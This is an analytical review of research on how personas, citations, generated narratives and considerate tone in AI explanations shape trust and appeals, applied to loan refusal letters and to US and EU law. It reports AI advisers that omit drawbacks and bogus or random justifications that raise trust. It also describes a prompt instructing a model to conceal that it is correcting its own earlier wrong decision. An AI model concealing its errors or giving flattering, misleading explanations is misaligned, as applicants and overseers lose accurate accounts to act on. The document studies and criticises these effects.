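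The persona had no detectable effect on the share of questions people answered correctly, how often they agreed with the assistant, or how satisfied they were. The extra page loads brought no visible gain in accuracy, but there were too few participants to show that the personas worked equally well. Trust was above the neutral point for both personas, even though each had just given a wrong answer. One participant was satisfied partly because the assistant "also pasted source links", but said they had not checked the links.

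### A popular adviser and its guidance

Critics of personas are most likely to cite the experiment in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025). Participants played investors whose preferences appeared in a short story. An AI adviser, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, asked about those preferences and then discussed four companies. The participants ranked the companies, and the researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's. In the personality part of the study, 31 people each used two advisers. One was extroverted, agreeable and open. The other was low on those three traits, conscientious and rather anxious.

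The measure of guidance was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Swapping two adjacent companies in a ranking of four lowers it from 1 to 0.8. People averaged 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one, so neither adviser helped much.

People nevertheless said they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 out of 7, against 4.89; p = 0.005). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the adviser that gave worse advice, and call this worrying.

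Both parts of that conclusion are weaker than they sound. The paper reports no significance test for the difference between 0.26 and 0.12. Rankings of four items vary a lot by chance, and by a rough calculation the standard error of such a difference is about 0.15, slightly more than the difference itself. Participants as a whole did not trust either adviser significantly more than the other (p = 0.60). A difference in what the researchers call emotional trust appeared only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71; p = 0.034). Judging from the averages, this group had 17 members, and the comparison was one of 14 between ratings of the two advisers.

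The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the extroverted adviser dwelt on an investment's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. The instruction about personality had changed which facts the investor heard. A bank that asked for an upbeat persona could similarly get a letter that mentions the seven months in the job but passes over the missed payments.

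Another part of the study shows the risk in tailoring. With an adviser that had no information about the investor, 29 people averaged a correlation of 0.11. With one that used the preferences it had collected, they averaged 0.31. This second average was 0.48 when the adviser had recorded most of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it had not, so wrong information may have been worse than none. Harder cases could also explain part of this gap, since the advisers performed worst on one of the three investor stories. Participants gave the two advisers almost the same ratings for trust and for how well each understood their needs.

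### What an expert title has to earn

An expert persona can mean a title shown to readers or a role prompt, an instruction such as "You are an experienced credit analyst" given only to the model. Many products use both, but each needs its own justification.

Adding a title such as "senior credit adviser" to a finished letter can change how readers treat the letter but not how accurate it is, and the title is false for an AI system. The case for titles is that people use them as shorthand for what a source is for, and a reader who knows nothing about debt ratios has to rely on something. That case holds only if the system is as good as the title suggests.

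Readers are badly placed to judge whether an adviser's advice is good. In the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, people rated both advisers at about 6 out of 7 for their knowledge of the stocks, even though people's own rankings after the conversations were barely related to the expert's. The ratings were not necessarily wrong, since an adviser may know a company well and still be poor at matching it to an investor. But people already rate an untitled adviser this highly, so a title is hardly needed to raise their opinion of it.

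A role prompt changes what the model writes, so it could in principle make the answers accurate enough to justify the title of expert. None of the persona experiments described here measured its effect on accuracy, and that effect can't safely be assumed. When Shi and colleagues told models to be warm, one model's mathematics score rose and its medical reasoning score fell. An instruction to be an expert may also improve accuracy on some tasks and reduce it on others.

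A role prompt's possible benefits depend on whether the language model recommends the decision or only explains it. If a separate scoring model has already refused the loan and the language model only writes the letter, the prompt cannot make the refusal more accurate. It could still affect the accuracy of the explanation. The letter might make fewer mistakes about whether a factor helped or hurt the application, but a model playing a lender with 20 years' experience might also mention experience it does not have. If the language model itself recommends the decision, the prompt could change the decision too.

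A developer can test whether a role prompt improves a model's decisions by running the same cases with and without it and counting the decisions that change. Suppose that on 500 past applications with known outcomes, the prompt corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 15. The net gain is five cases, but a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time even if the prompt had no real effect on accuracy. The developer would need many more cases before claiming that the model performs like a credit analyst.

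The gain in accuracy also has to be large enough to offset the title's effect on readers. In the earlier example, the system makes 20 wrong decisions in 100, and officers accept 40% of those, or eight. If a title raised that share to 60%, they would accept 12. To get back to eight, the role prompt would have to cut wrong decisions from 20 to about 13, which means raising accuracy from 80% to nearly 87%. These figures are invented, and a real title might have a smaller effect, but a bank can substitute its own.

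### Where a persona is worth having

The best argument for a persona is that it can make explanations clearer. A description of the intended reader gives a language model a specific audience to write for, and VEXA's calmer persona made explanations easier to read with almost no loss of the detector's evidence. A reader who understands an explanation is more likely to notice when it is wrong. This kind of persona needs no name, job or history, because the reader never has to see it.

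An accurate role label can also help. An applicant who sees "Automated credit check" can tell that no person has weighed the case, which is a good reason to ask for a human review. It is unknown whether applicants would ask, because these experiments compared experts with peers, friends and fundraisers, and never with a plain description of the software.

Degachi and colleagues propose a more ambitious system for readers with low health literacy. It would be warm and informal when its confidence was high, and colder and more scientific when its confidence was low, in the hope that the colder tone would prompt readers to check the sources. Like any other hedge, this depends on a signal of how confident the system is, but a change in tone is harder to interpret than an explicit statement. A bank that writes "This was a close decision" tells applicants what it knows, whereas they could read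 a colder tone in many ways. The more scientific prose would also be harder to understand just when understanding matters most.

Tailoring has the strongest evidence of an effect on what people do, so it needs the most control. It is easiest to defend when it helps an applicant work out what to do after the decision, for example by telling a self-employed person which documents to send with a request for review. Tailoring the reasons for the decision is hardest to defend, because it can make a refusal feel right without making it any better supported. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing people an untailored version alongside the tailored one and letting them remove personal details. A bank could provide the untailored version through a link in the letter.

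A bank that still wants to use the persona "senior credit adviser" should test the title and the writing style separately, since readers infer one from the other. Four versions of the letter would be enough, with the titles "senior credit adviser" and "automated credit check" each paired with plain and technical wording. Each officer should see only one version, for both right and wrong refusals. If officers accept more wrong refusals under the adviser title in both wordings, technical vocabulary doesn't explain the effect, and the bank should drop the title.

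## Choosing what evidence the explanation displays

A persona suggests that a qualified person vouches for an explanation, while citations, exact figures, technical terms and connected reasoning suggest that evidence supports it. Suppose the bank adds links to two documents and rewrites the main sentence of its loan letter to read, "Your DTI of 48.3% exceeds our affordability tolerance, which, taken with two missed payments and limited job tenure, indicates elevated repayment risk."

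The decimal place suggests a careful calculation, "affordability tolerance" suggests that the bank has a written limit, and the links suggest that anyone could check both. "Taken with" suggests that the model combined the three factors as the sentence describes. All of this may be true, but the sentence would look the same if the bank had no such limit and the links led to another customer's file.

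Adding evidence to an explanation also adds claims, so experiments on displayed evidence mostly compare an explanation with a fuller version of it. Their results therefore combine the effect of the new information with the effect of looking well supported.

There is less research on figures and technical terms than on citations and narratives. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* cites work by Ehsan and colleagues (2024) in which people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. The closest evidence on technical terms is the experiment by Degachi and colleagues in which most readers thought scientific-sounding health advice came from an expert, but the experiment varied the whole style, not just the vocabulary.

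### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to type ten questions of their own into a website and rate from 1 to 10 how much they trusted each answer. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that displayed a web address when the person moved the mouse over it. For some people the addresses came from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, and for others they were random addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

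People trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, and the difference between one and five was not significant. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did.

The number of citations had a small effect, accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings (F = 10.23, p < 0.001), and trust was already high without any citations, at 7.73 out of 10. The p-value is too low because the test treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten ratings and saw the same number of citations every time. If ratings from the same person correlate at 0.3, a rough calculation lowers F to about 2.8 and raises p to about 0.06. The researchers did not record whether the answers were right, so the experiment cannot show whether people's trust matched the answers' accuracy.

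### What the fall among checkers can show

Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and they trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's work on trust, which they read as implying that people stop monitoring those they trust. On that reading, participants checked citations because they already distrusted the answers.

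Alternatively, people may have lost trust because they saw an irrelevant address. The data cannot show which came first, because people chose what to check, as they did with the optional verification button in the health-assistant experiment. Some checks may also have been accidental, with the mouse just passing over a number. That would help explain why people with five numbers on the screen checked more often than people with one.

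If checking a citation informs people, it should lower their trust mainly when the citation is irrelevant. The natural test is to compare random with relevant citations, both among checked answers and among unchecked ones. Ding and colleagues instead compared trust in checked answers with random citations (7.55) and in answers without citations (7.73). The difference was not significant (p = 0.38), with a rough 95% interval from 0.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher for the checked answers. Perhaps checking removed undeserved trust in the answers with random citations. But the figures would look the same if the people who checked were sceptical from the start. Displaying the citations' addresses in full to a randomly chosen half of the readers would distinguish these two explanations.

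### Real sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did vary whether the answers were right. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta was right on half of them. Its answer appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate.

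| What accompanied Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer would want from displayed evidence.

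Every participant saw answers with and without links, so comparing the two does not depend on who chose to click. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the correct answer 19.5% of the time if there were no links, 24.2% if they saw links and ignored them, and 37.0% if they opened one, so even those who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer. The last two figures may partly reflect what kind of person clicks.

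Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the system is right. Sources alone led to the most correct answers when Theta was wrong, and sources with an explanation did best when Theta was right. If these rates held elsewhere, adding the explanation would produce more correct answers once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Even then, the explanation can lose money if accepting a wrong decision costs much more than rejecting a right one. If 80 of 100 decisions were right, the explanation would lead officers to accept 1.7 more wrong decisions and reject 5.2 fewer right ones. Using the earlier example's costs of $500 for each wrong decision accepted and $50 for each right one rejected, the explanation would cost $870 and save $260.

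Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65.3% of people said they would ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, but only 27.6% said so if it included one.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. They agreed with about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

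A contradiction like this helps a reader because it exposes the error in the answer. A bank that uses a language model to polish its explanations could remove the contradiction and leave the wrong decision in place. The bank would be safer checking for contradictions before polishing the text and sending those cases to a reviewer. It can't rely on readers to catch them all, since about seven in ten accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted.

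Readers may also mistake evidence for an account of how the system worked. In sessions before the experiment, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. One took citations as a sign that the information "came from this source". That would have been wrong in both experiments, because Ding and colleagues searched for web pages after GPT-4 had written its answers, and Kim and colleagues took their links from a different AI system. Such links can help to show that an answer is true, but they do not show how the system produced it.

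### Factual and subjective questions

A source can help only readers who think the question needs one. In *Trust Me on This*, 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers of unequal quality and chose the one they trusted more. They then compared each pair again with added information about each answer. Depending on the question, this information listed supporting passages (source attribution), linked each statement to a passage (factual grounding) or named topics the answer had missed (information coverage). The information was truthful, so a weaker answer might carry a notice that it had "no traceable origin".

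Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. The paper's introduction reports that source attribution had the strongest effect, but only for factual or technical questions, and that workers largely ignored it for subjective ones. The counts do not show that it had the strongest effect, since preferences moved from the worse answer to the better one in 23 cases with source attribution, 27 with factual grounding and 19 with information coverage.

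The contrast between factual and subjective questions is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study offers little evidence for it. The contrast rests on workers' written comments, such as "Sources are not needed for subjective questions", and the researchers did not test source attribution on matched sets of both kinds of question. Six workers also supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so a few people's opinions could have shaped the result.

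If this is right, it matters for loan letters because a refusal mixes fact with judgement. Payslips can confirm that debt payments take 48% of the applicant's income, but not that 48% is too much. If one sentence makes both claims and ends with a link to the payslips, the link may seem to support both. The bank could put that link directly after the figure and add a separate link to the lending policy, if the policy contains the limit.

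### Narratives about a model's output

Charts of a model's workings are hard to read, so developers now have language models turn them into prose. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) measured how that prose affects ratings. Its 128 participants saw charts from seven settings, including credit risk and heart attack risk, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

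Nearly all of the rise in trust went together with a rise in perceived understanding. But the researchers did not test what people had understood, and they accept that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding. Although the text had six parts, people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included it, and the increase was not significant (p = 0.09). Many may have skimmed the text or read it instead of studying the chart.

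The text also gave people new reasons for trust. For a system that finds faulty circuit boards, it said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The researchers had asked for accuracy improvements of this kind in their prompt. Some of the added trust may therefore have been a sensible response to evidence that was in the text but not in the chart.

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether such narratives improve decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about a model's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models, rather than people, then made all 2,730 judgements. In each task they saw the data and the SHAP scores, with or without a narrative.

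| Task for the language models | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a separate experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
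| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was significant. In the separate experiment, the judges sometimes received a narrative about the wrong week. Their confidence averaged 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence, whatever its content. The evidence is only suggestive, because the rise with the wrong narrative was just short of significance (p = 0.051) and narratives had no significant effect on confidence in the first task.

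For the last row, the researchers corrupted the household's recent consumption figures so that cold weeks showed low use and warm weeks showed high use. The narratives described the resulting forecasts as if they made sense, and the judges then caught half as many of them but became slightly better at recognising reliable forecasts. Their d′, which measures how well they told good forecasts from bad, was about 1.1 in both conditions, so the narratives seem to have made them readier to call any forecast reliable.

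*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 320 people who judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the relevant facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also saw a narrative in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

People followed the prediction more often with a neutral narrative than with no narrative (p = 0.03), but narratives did not detectably change how often people were right (p = 0.44). In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extremely persuasive narratives, some of which used exaggerated or manipulative language, did not raise reliance further, and people took longer to decide after reading them. These results occurred even though participants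 learned after every decision whether they had been right, which is more feedback than most loan officers get.

People and language models therefore both became more accepting but not more accurate. Length may be part of the reason, since longer explanations also raised confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues without helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers in these tasks already had the facts, so the narrative had little to add. It might help more when an officer would otherwise see only a score.

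### Bogus reasons for Eurovision results

People suspected that empty reasons can be persuasive long before language models existed. In 1978, Langer and colleagues studied "placebic" justifications, which convey no information. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to AI-written text and proposed the term "bogus explanation" for a plausible explanation that has no connection with how the system works.

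Eighty people guessed whether each of ten songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They then saw the predictions of a fictional AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw reasons that ChatGPT had invented around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. The researchers chose the lines at random because ChatGPT had often come up with sensible grounds for a prediction when they first let it write freely.

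Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus reasons switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. But the group that saw bogus reasons reported more trust (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). Neither result is reliable, because the differences were not statistically significant, only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the group with reasons had already done better before seeing them.

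Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out this mismatch in the comments. A reader of a loan letter might likewise accept a remark about "spending habits" from a system that had no access to the applicant's bank statements.

### How often people question an answer

Outside experiments, no researcher asks people to rate an answer, but their replies show whether they doubted it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from 2025 and earlier, drawn from two existing collections, one of conversations that users had shared publicly and one of conversations that users had agreed to let researchers record. In each exchange, an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied.

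Users questioned the assistant in 28.7% of these replies, by asking for evidence or confirmation, or by disputing the answer. This figure does not measure how often people doubt answers overall, because the study left out answers that received no reply, and the records do not show whether anyone opened a link or looked elsewhere. A language model sorted the replies, and one person checked a sample of its labels.

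Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, about 71% or more of the exchanges contained questions or objections. A bank can therefore infer little from the 28.7% average about how closely a typical applicant will examine a letter.

The assistants often mentioned evidence without providing it. About 31.9% of answers used phrases that invoked research, experts or reports, while 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the phrase detector made mistakes and the saved records may be missing links that users saw. Even so, Biswas and Lin are right to recommend that audits count mentions of evidence separately from evidence that a reader can open, because otherwise a bank could raise its transparency score by adding "according to our records" to every letter.

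### Would the cue disappear if the support did?

A designer can test displayed evidence by removing the support for a claim and running the system again. If the display stays the same, readers can't use it to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Random citations and the narratives that explained corrupted electricity data both fail this test. The notices in *Trust Me on This* pass because answers without sources received a different notice.

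| What the loan letter displays | How to remove the support | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the credit record | Replace the record with another customer's | The link disappears, or the system stops the letter |
| "48.3%" | Delete the payslips from the file | The letter no longer gives a figure |
| "Exceeds our affordability tolerance" | Remove the limit from the lending policy | The phrase disappears |
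| A sentence on how the three factors combined | Supply the SHAP scores from another application | The system reports a mismatch |

The bank should run the test on many letters and count how often each display still appears. Suppose 80% of the reasons in its letters are supported, and a link appears beside 95% of those. If a link also appears beside 90% of unsupported reasons, a reason with a link has an 81% chance of being supported, barely above the 80% for all reasons. If links appear beside only 10% of unsupported reasons, the chance is 97%.

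Some readers will notice when a link is missing. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources. Other readers will miss it, so a plain statement such as "We could not confirm this figure" is a stronger signal than a blank space.

Deleting the payslips tests only whether the figure depends on evidence about the applicant. The bank still needs to rerun the model with changed inputs to find out whether the ratio counted against the applicant.

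## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An investor who doubts an adviser's recommendation can ignore it, but a loan applicant cannot ignore a refusal, because it takes effect whether they believe it or not. They can only accept or challenge it, so for them calibrated trust means accepting sound refusals and contesting unsound ones. Overreliance is accepting a refusal that the bank should have reversed, and underreliance is appealing against a sound one.

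The applicant also knows things the loan officer doesn't. For example, they probably know better than anyone at the bank whether they missed two payments. An explanation is most useful to them if it states the facts the system used in a form they can check against their own records.

A bank that receives few appeals can't conclude that its applicants find its refusals fair, because an applicant who thinks a refusal was wrong may still not appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people who had content removed by online platforms. Of these people, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 said they did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply.

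### Measuring whether people appeal when they should

For applicants, a better test of a refusal letter is whether they can name the real reasons for the decision, notice errors in their data, and appeal in the right cases. Trust ratings are weak evidence of whether the letter works.

For the first, the bank can ask volunteers to put the letter away and say why the system refused the loan, then compare their answers with the reasons that passed the claim-by-claim audit. It should count invented reasons as well as correct ones. For the second, it can give each volunteer a fictional file with payslips and a credit record, and plant an error, such as a third missed payment, in half of the letters. Volunteers will know a fictional file less well than applicants know their own lives, so this test may understate how many errors real applicants would catch.

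The third measure needs a definition of a wrong refusal. Repayment can't supply one, because the bank never observes it for refused applicants, but a test can count a refusal as wrong if correcting the planted error reverses it. The bank can then calculate:

appeal discrimination = share of wrong refusals appealed − share of sound refusals appealed

Suppose 20 of 100 refusals are wrong, and volunteers read either a plain letter or a considerate one. The figures are invented.

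| Letter | Wrong refusals appealed | Sound refusals appealed | All appeals | Appeal discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 | 40 points |
| Considerate | 7 of 20 (35%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 15 | 25 points |

The considerate letter nearly halves the number of appeals. The eight unnecessary appeals it prevents would mostly have taken up staff time, but five more people would go without a loan they should have had. A bank that tracked only the number of appeals would still prefer this letter.

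Finding an error isn't always enough to justify an appeal. If the applicant's true debt ratio is 47% and the model would refuse them at 47% too, correcting the figure will not get them the loan. They need to know which changes would alter the decision. A study in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) used a fictional applicant, Esme, whom a bank refused when she had four existing loans. Participants chose the more useful of two statements: that the bank would still have refused her with three loans, or that it would still have refused her with two. If the bank had counted one loan too many, she could infer from either statement that correcting the count would not change the result. If it had counted two too many, she could infer this only from the second statement.

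Knowing how close the decision was can help too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that information about a model's uncertainty is not really an explanation but can still help someone argue for a reversal. Telling the person "This was a close decision" could help in this way, if the bank can reliably tell how close it was.

An applicant first has to know that an appeal is possible. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of written policy submissions, says a person must learn that someone has made a decision and that there is a process for contesting it, understand enough to judge whether to use that process, and then be able to reach the review. A test should record the step at which people stop. If volunteers find the planted error but not the appeal form, the bank needs to move the form, and changing the tone won't help.

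### Experiments with unfavourable decisions

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) reported the standard early experiments on this subject in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer gave someone bad news about a loan, a promotion, a car insurance price, an overbooked flight or a frozen bank account, and varied the explanation among four styles. The table applies each style to the loan refusal.

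| Style | What it reports | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each factor counted | "Debt ratio −6, missed payments −3, time in job −1." |
| Sensitivity | What would have changed the result | "With a debt ratio of 38%, we would have approved the loan." |
| Case-based | A similar case from the past | "A customer with similar debts failed to repay." |
| Demographic | Results for people in the same group | "We refuse 40% of applicants your age." |

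In a lab, 19 people thought aloud while judging 15 cases. Online, 325 people in five groups of 65 rated 12 cases each. Each group saw either one of four explanation styles or no explanation. Another 65 people saw the same person receive bad news from four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it considered appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the outcome.

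Explanation style mattered mainly to people who could compare several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of style. The second result is more relevant to a bank, because each applicant receives only one letter. It gives little reason to expect the choice among the four styles to greatly change how fair a refusal seems. However, by a rough calculation, a comparison between groups of 65 could easily miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

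The styles differ much more in what an applicant can do with them. A sensitivity explanation gives the applicant a figure to check and a target to aim for, while a demographic explanation gives neither. One participant complained that a demographic explanation contained "no information you can do anything with".

These experiments varied the information in the explanation, so they cannot show the effect of tone. They also left out ratings of interactional justice, psychologists' term for being treated with dignity and respect, which tone would be most likely to change. Binns and colleagues found in preliminary tests that people had trouble applying such questions to a computer's decision about a fictional person, so their final questions covered the information, the process and the outcome.

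None of the experiments described here varies only the tone, empathy or apparent author of a refusal and then measures whether people appeal correctly, so designers who need to know that will have to test it themselves. Measuring perceived fairness instead would be a poor substitute. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue that researchers should study an explanation's effect on perceived fairness in relation to people's right to contest the decision. They also want explanations to cover why an organisation built and deployed the system. That would let an applicant object to the rule itself, for example by asking why seven months in a job should count against anyone, but it would make every letter longer. A link to the lending policy could serve the few who want to make that challenge.

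### Whether considerate wording helps people or pacifies them

The case for considerate wording starts from research on human decisions, which Binns and colleagues summarise. People can see a decision as just even when it goes against them. A thorough explanation helps them judge whether the process was fair, and if they think it was, they are more likely to think the outcome was fair too. On this view, an applicant who receives a respectful and informative letter can accept a disappointing result without feeling cheated.

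Participants' comments suggest that readers judge automated decisions by the standards of social behaviour. After a system rejected an employee for promotion, one participant said sarcastically, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Another called a system "rude". Part of the complaint was about automation itself, which kinder wording can't fix, though a brusque letter would probably make it worse. There is less evidence that considerate wording also improves understanding, because An and colleagues did not test VEXA's more readable explanations on ordinary readers.

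The case against considerate wording relies on the same psychology. If a respectful letter makes the process seem fair, and a fair process makes the outcome seem deserved, the letter will make the outcome seem deserved even when the bank has used the wrong data. One of Binns's participants approved of a loan refusal that said how much more income the applicant would have needed, calling it the right thing to "reject him, but give him alternatives". The alternatives were useful, but they did not show that the refusal was correct. Binns and colleagues worry about explanation styles that exploit cognitive biases to inflate people's sense of justice. The quiz in which a warm chatbot won more agreement for its wrong answers is similar evidence, although its participants were choosing answers, not deciding whether to appeal.

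Advice can have a similar effect. Van den Bulck and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a refusal letter in which the main reason is that the applicant asked to repay over 48 months, when approved applicants averaged about 18. The letter recommends a much shorter loan next time. Suppose the applicant had actually asked for 24 months and someone had typed 48. An attentive reader could catch the wrong figure in the letter, but the closing advice directs them towards a new application instead of a correction.

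A considerate explanation can also conceal a mistake. A prompt in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) tells a model that its earlier loan decision was wrong and asks it to decide again. The model must write to the applicant in a "polite, encouraging tone" and give no sign that it is correcting a previous decision. The instruction may be meant only to produce clean training examples, but in a live service it would hide the system's earlier mistake from applicants.

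*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to choose between different apologies that chatbots gave for their own errors. Of the comments in favour of apologies that explained what had gone wrong, 51% praised the explanation and 16% mentioned human-like empathy. Of the criticisms from people who rejected such apologies, 19% were about unnecessary information and 12% about excuses or shifted blame. But a bank that issues a sound refusal has made no error, so its apology can only express regret for the disappointment, and the comments suggest keeping it short.

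Both sides of the dispute could be right about the same letter, and the evidence does not show which effect is larger. The risk probably comes less from "we are sorry" than from assurances that the process was sound or wording that presents the refusal as settled. A bank can keep the apology and remove the rest of that language without upsetting the reader much more.

### What the law requires of the content

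In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). A refusal notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. The lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

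The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds what amounts to a faithfulness requirement. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. A bank whose model relied on postcodes would therefore break the rule by citing debt, missed payments and time in the job, even if those facts were true. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is sufficient. The comment also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

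The rules leave the tone to the lender. The sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a bare checklist and a letter that thanks the applicant and expresses regret, and proper use of either satisfies the duty to give reasons. The letter says the request was "carefully considered." The sample for credit-scoring systems also expresses regret but omits that claim, and a bank with an automated model should omit it too unless a person did consider the case.

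In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one about complex algorithms and the other about the sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B itself. The regulation has also changed since July 21, 2026, but the law firm Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons. The three changes it lists concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

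A US notice does not have to include a way to appeal to the lender. If the lender used a credit report, however, it must tell the applicant so in the notice, and the sample forms explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors with the agency that supplied it.

EU law requires more explanation of how the system used the data. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, the explanation must let the person understand and challenge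 the decision. It must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so the person can tell which of their data the system used and how.

The court added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, much as a sensitivity explanation does. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights. The GDPR also gives people the right to contest such decisions and obtain human intervention.

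The EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it should matter most where the GDPR provides no such right, for example when a loan officer makes the decision after weighing a model's output.

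Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists as the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the rules on Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but not Article 86.

The right may still have limited practical effect for now. The postponed provisions include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under this exemption, an older loan model could remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027.

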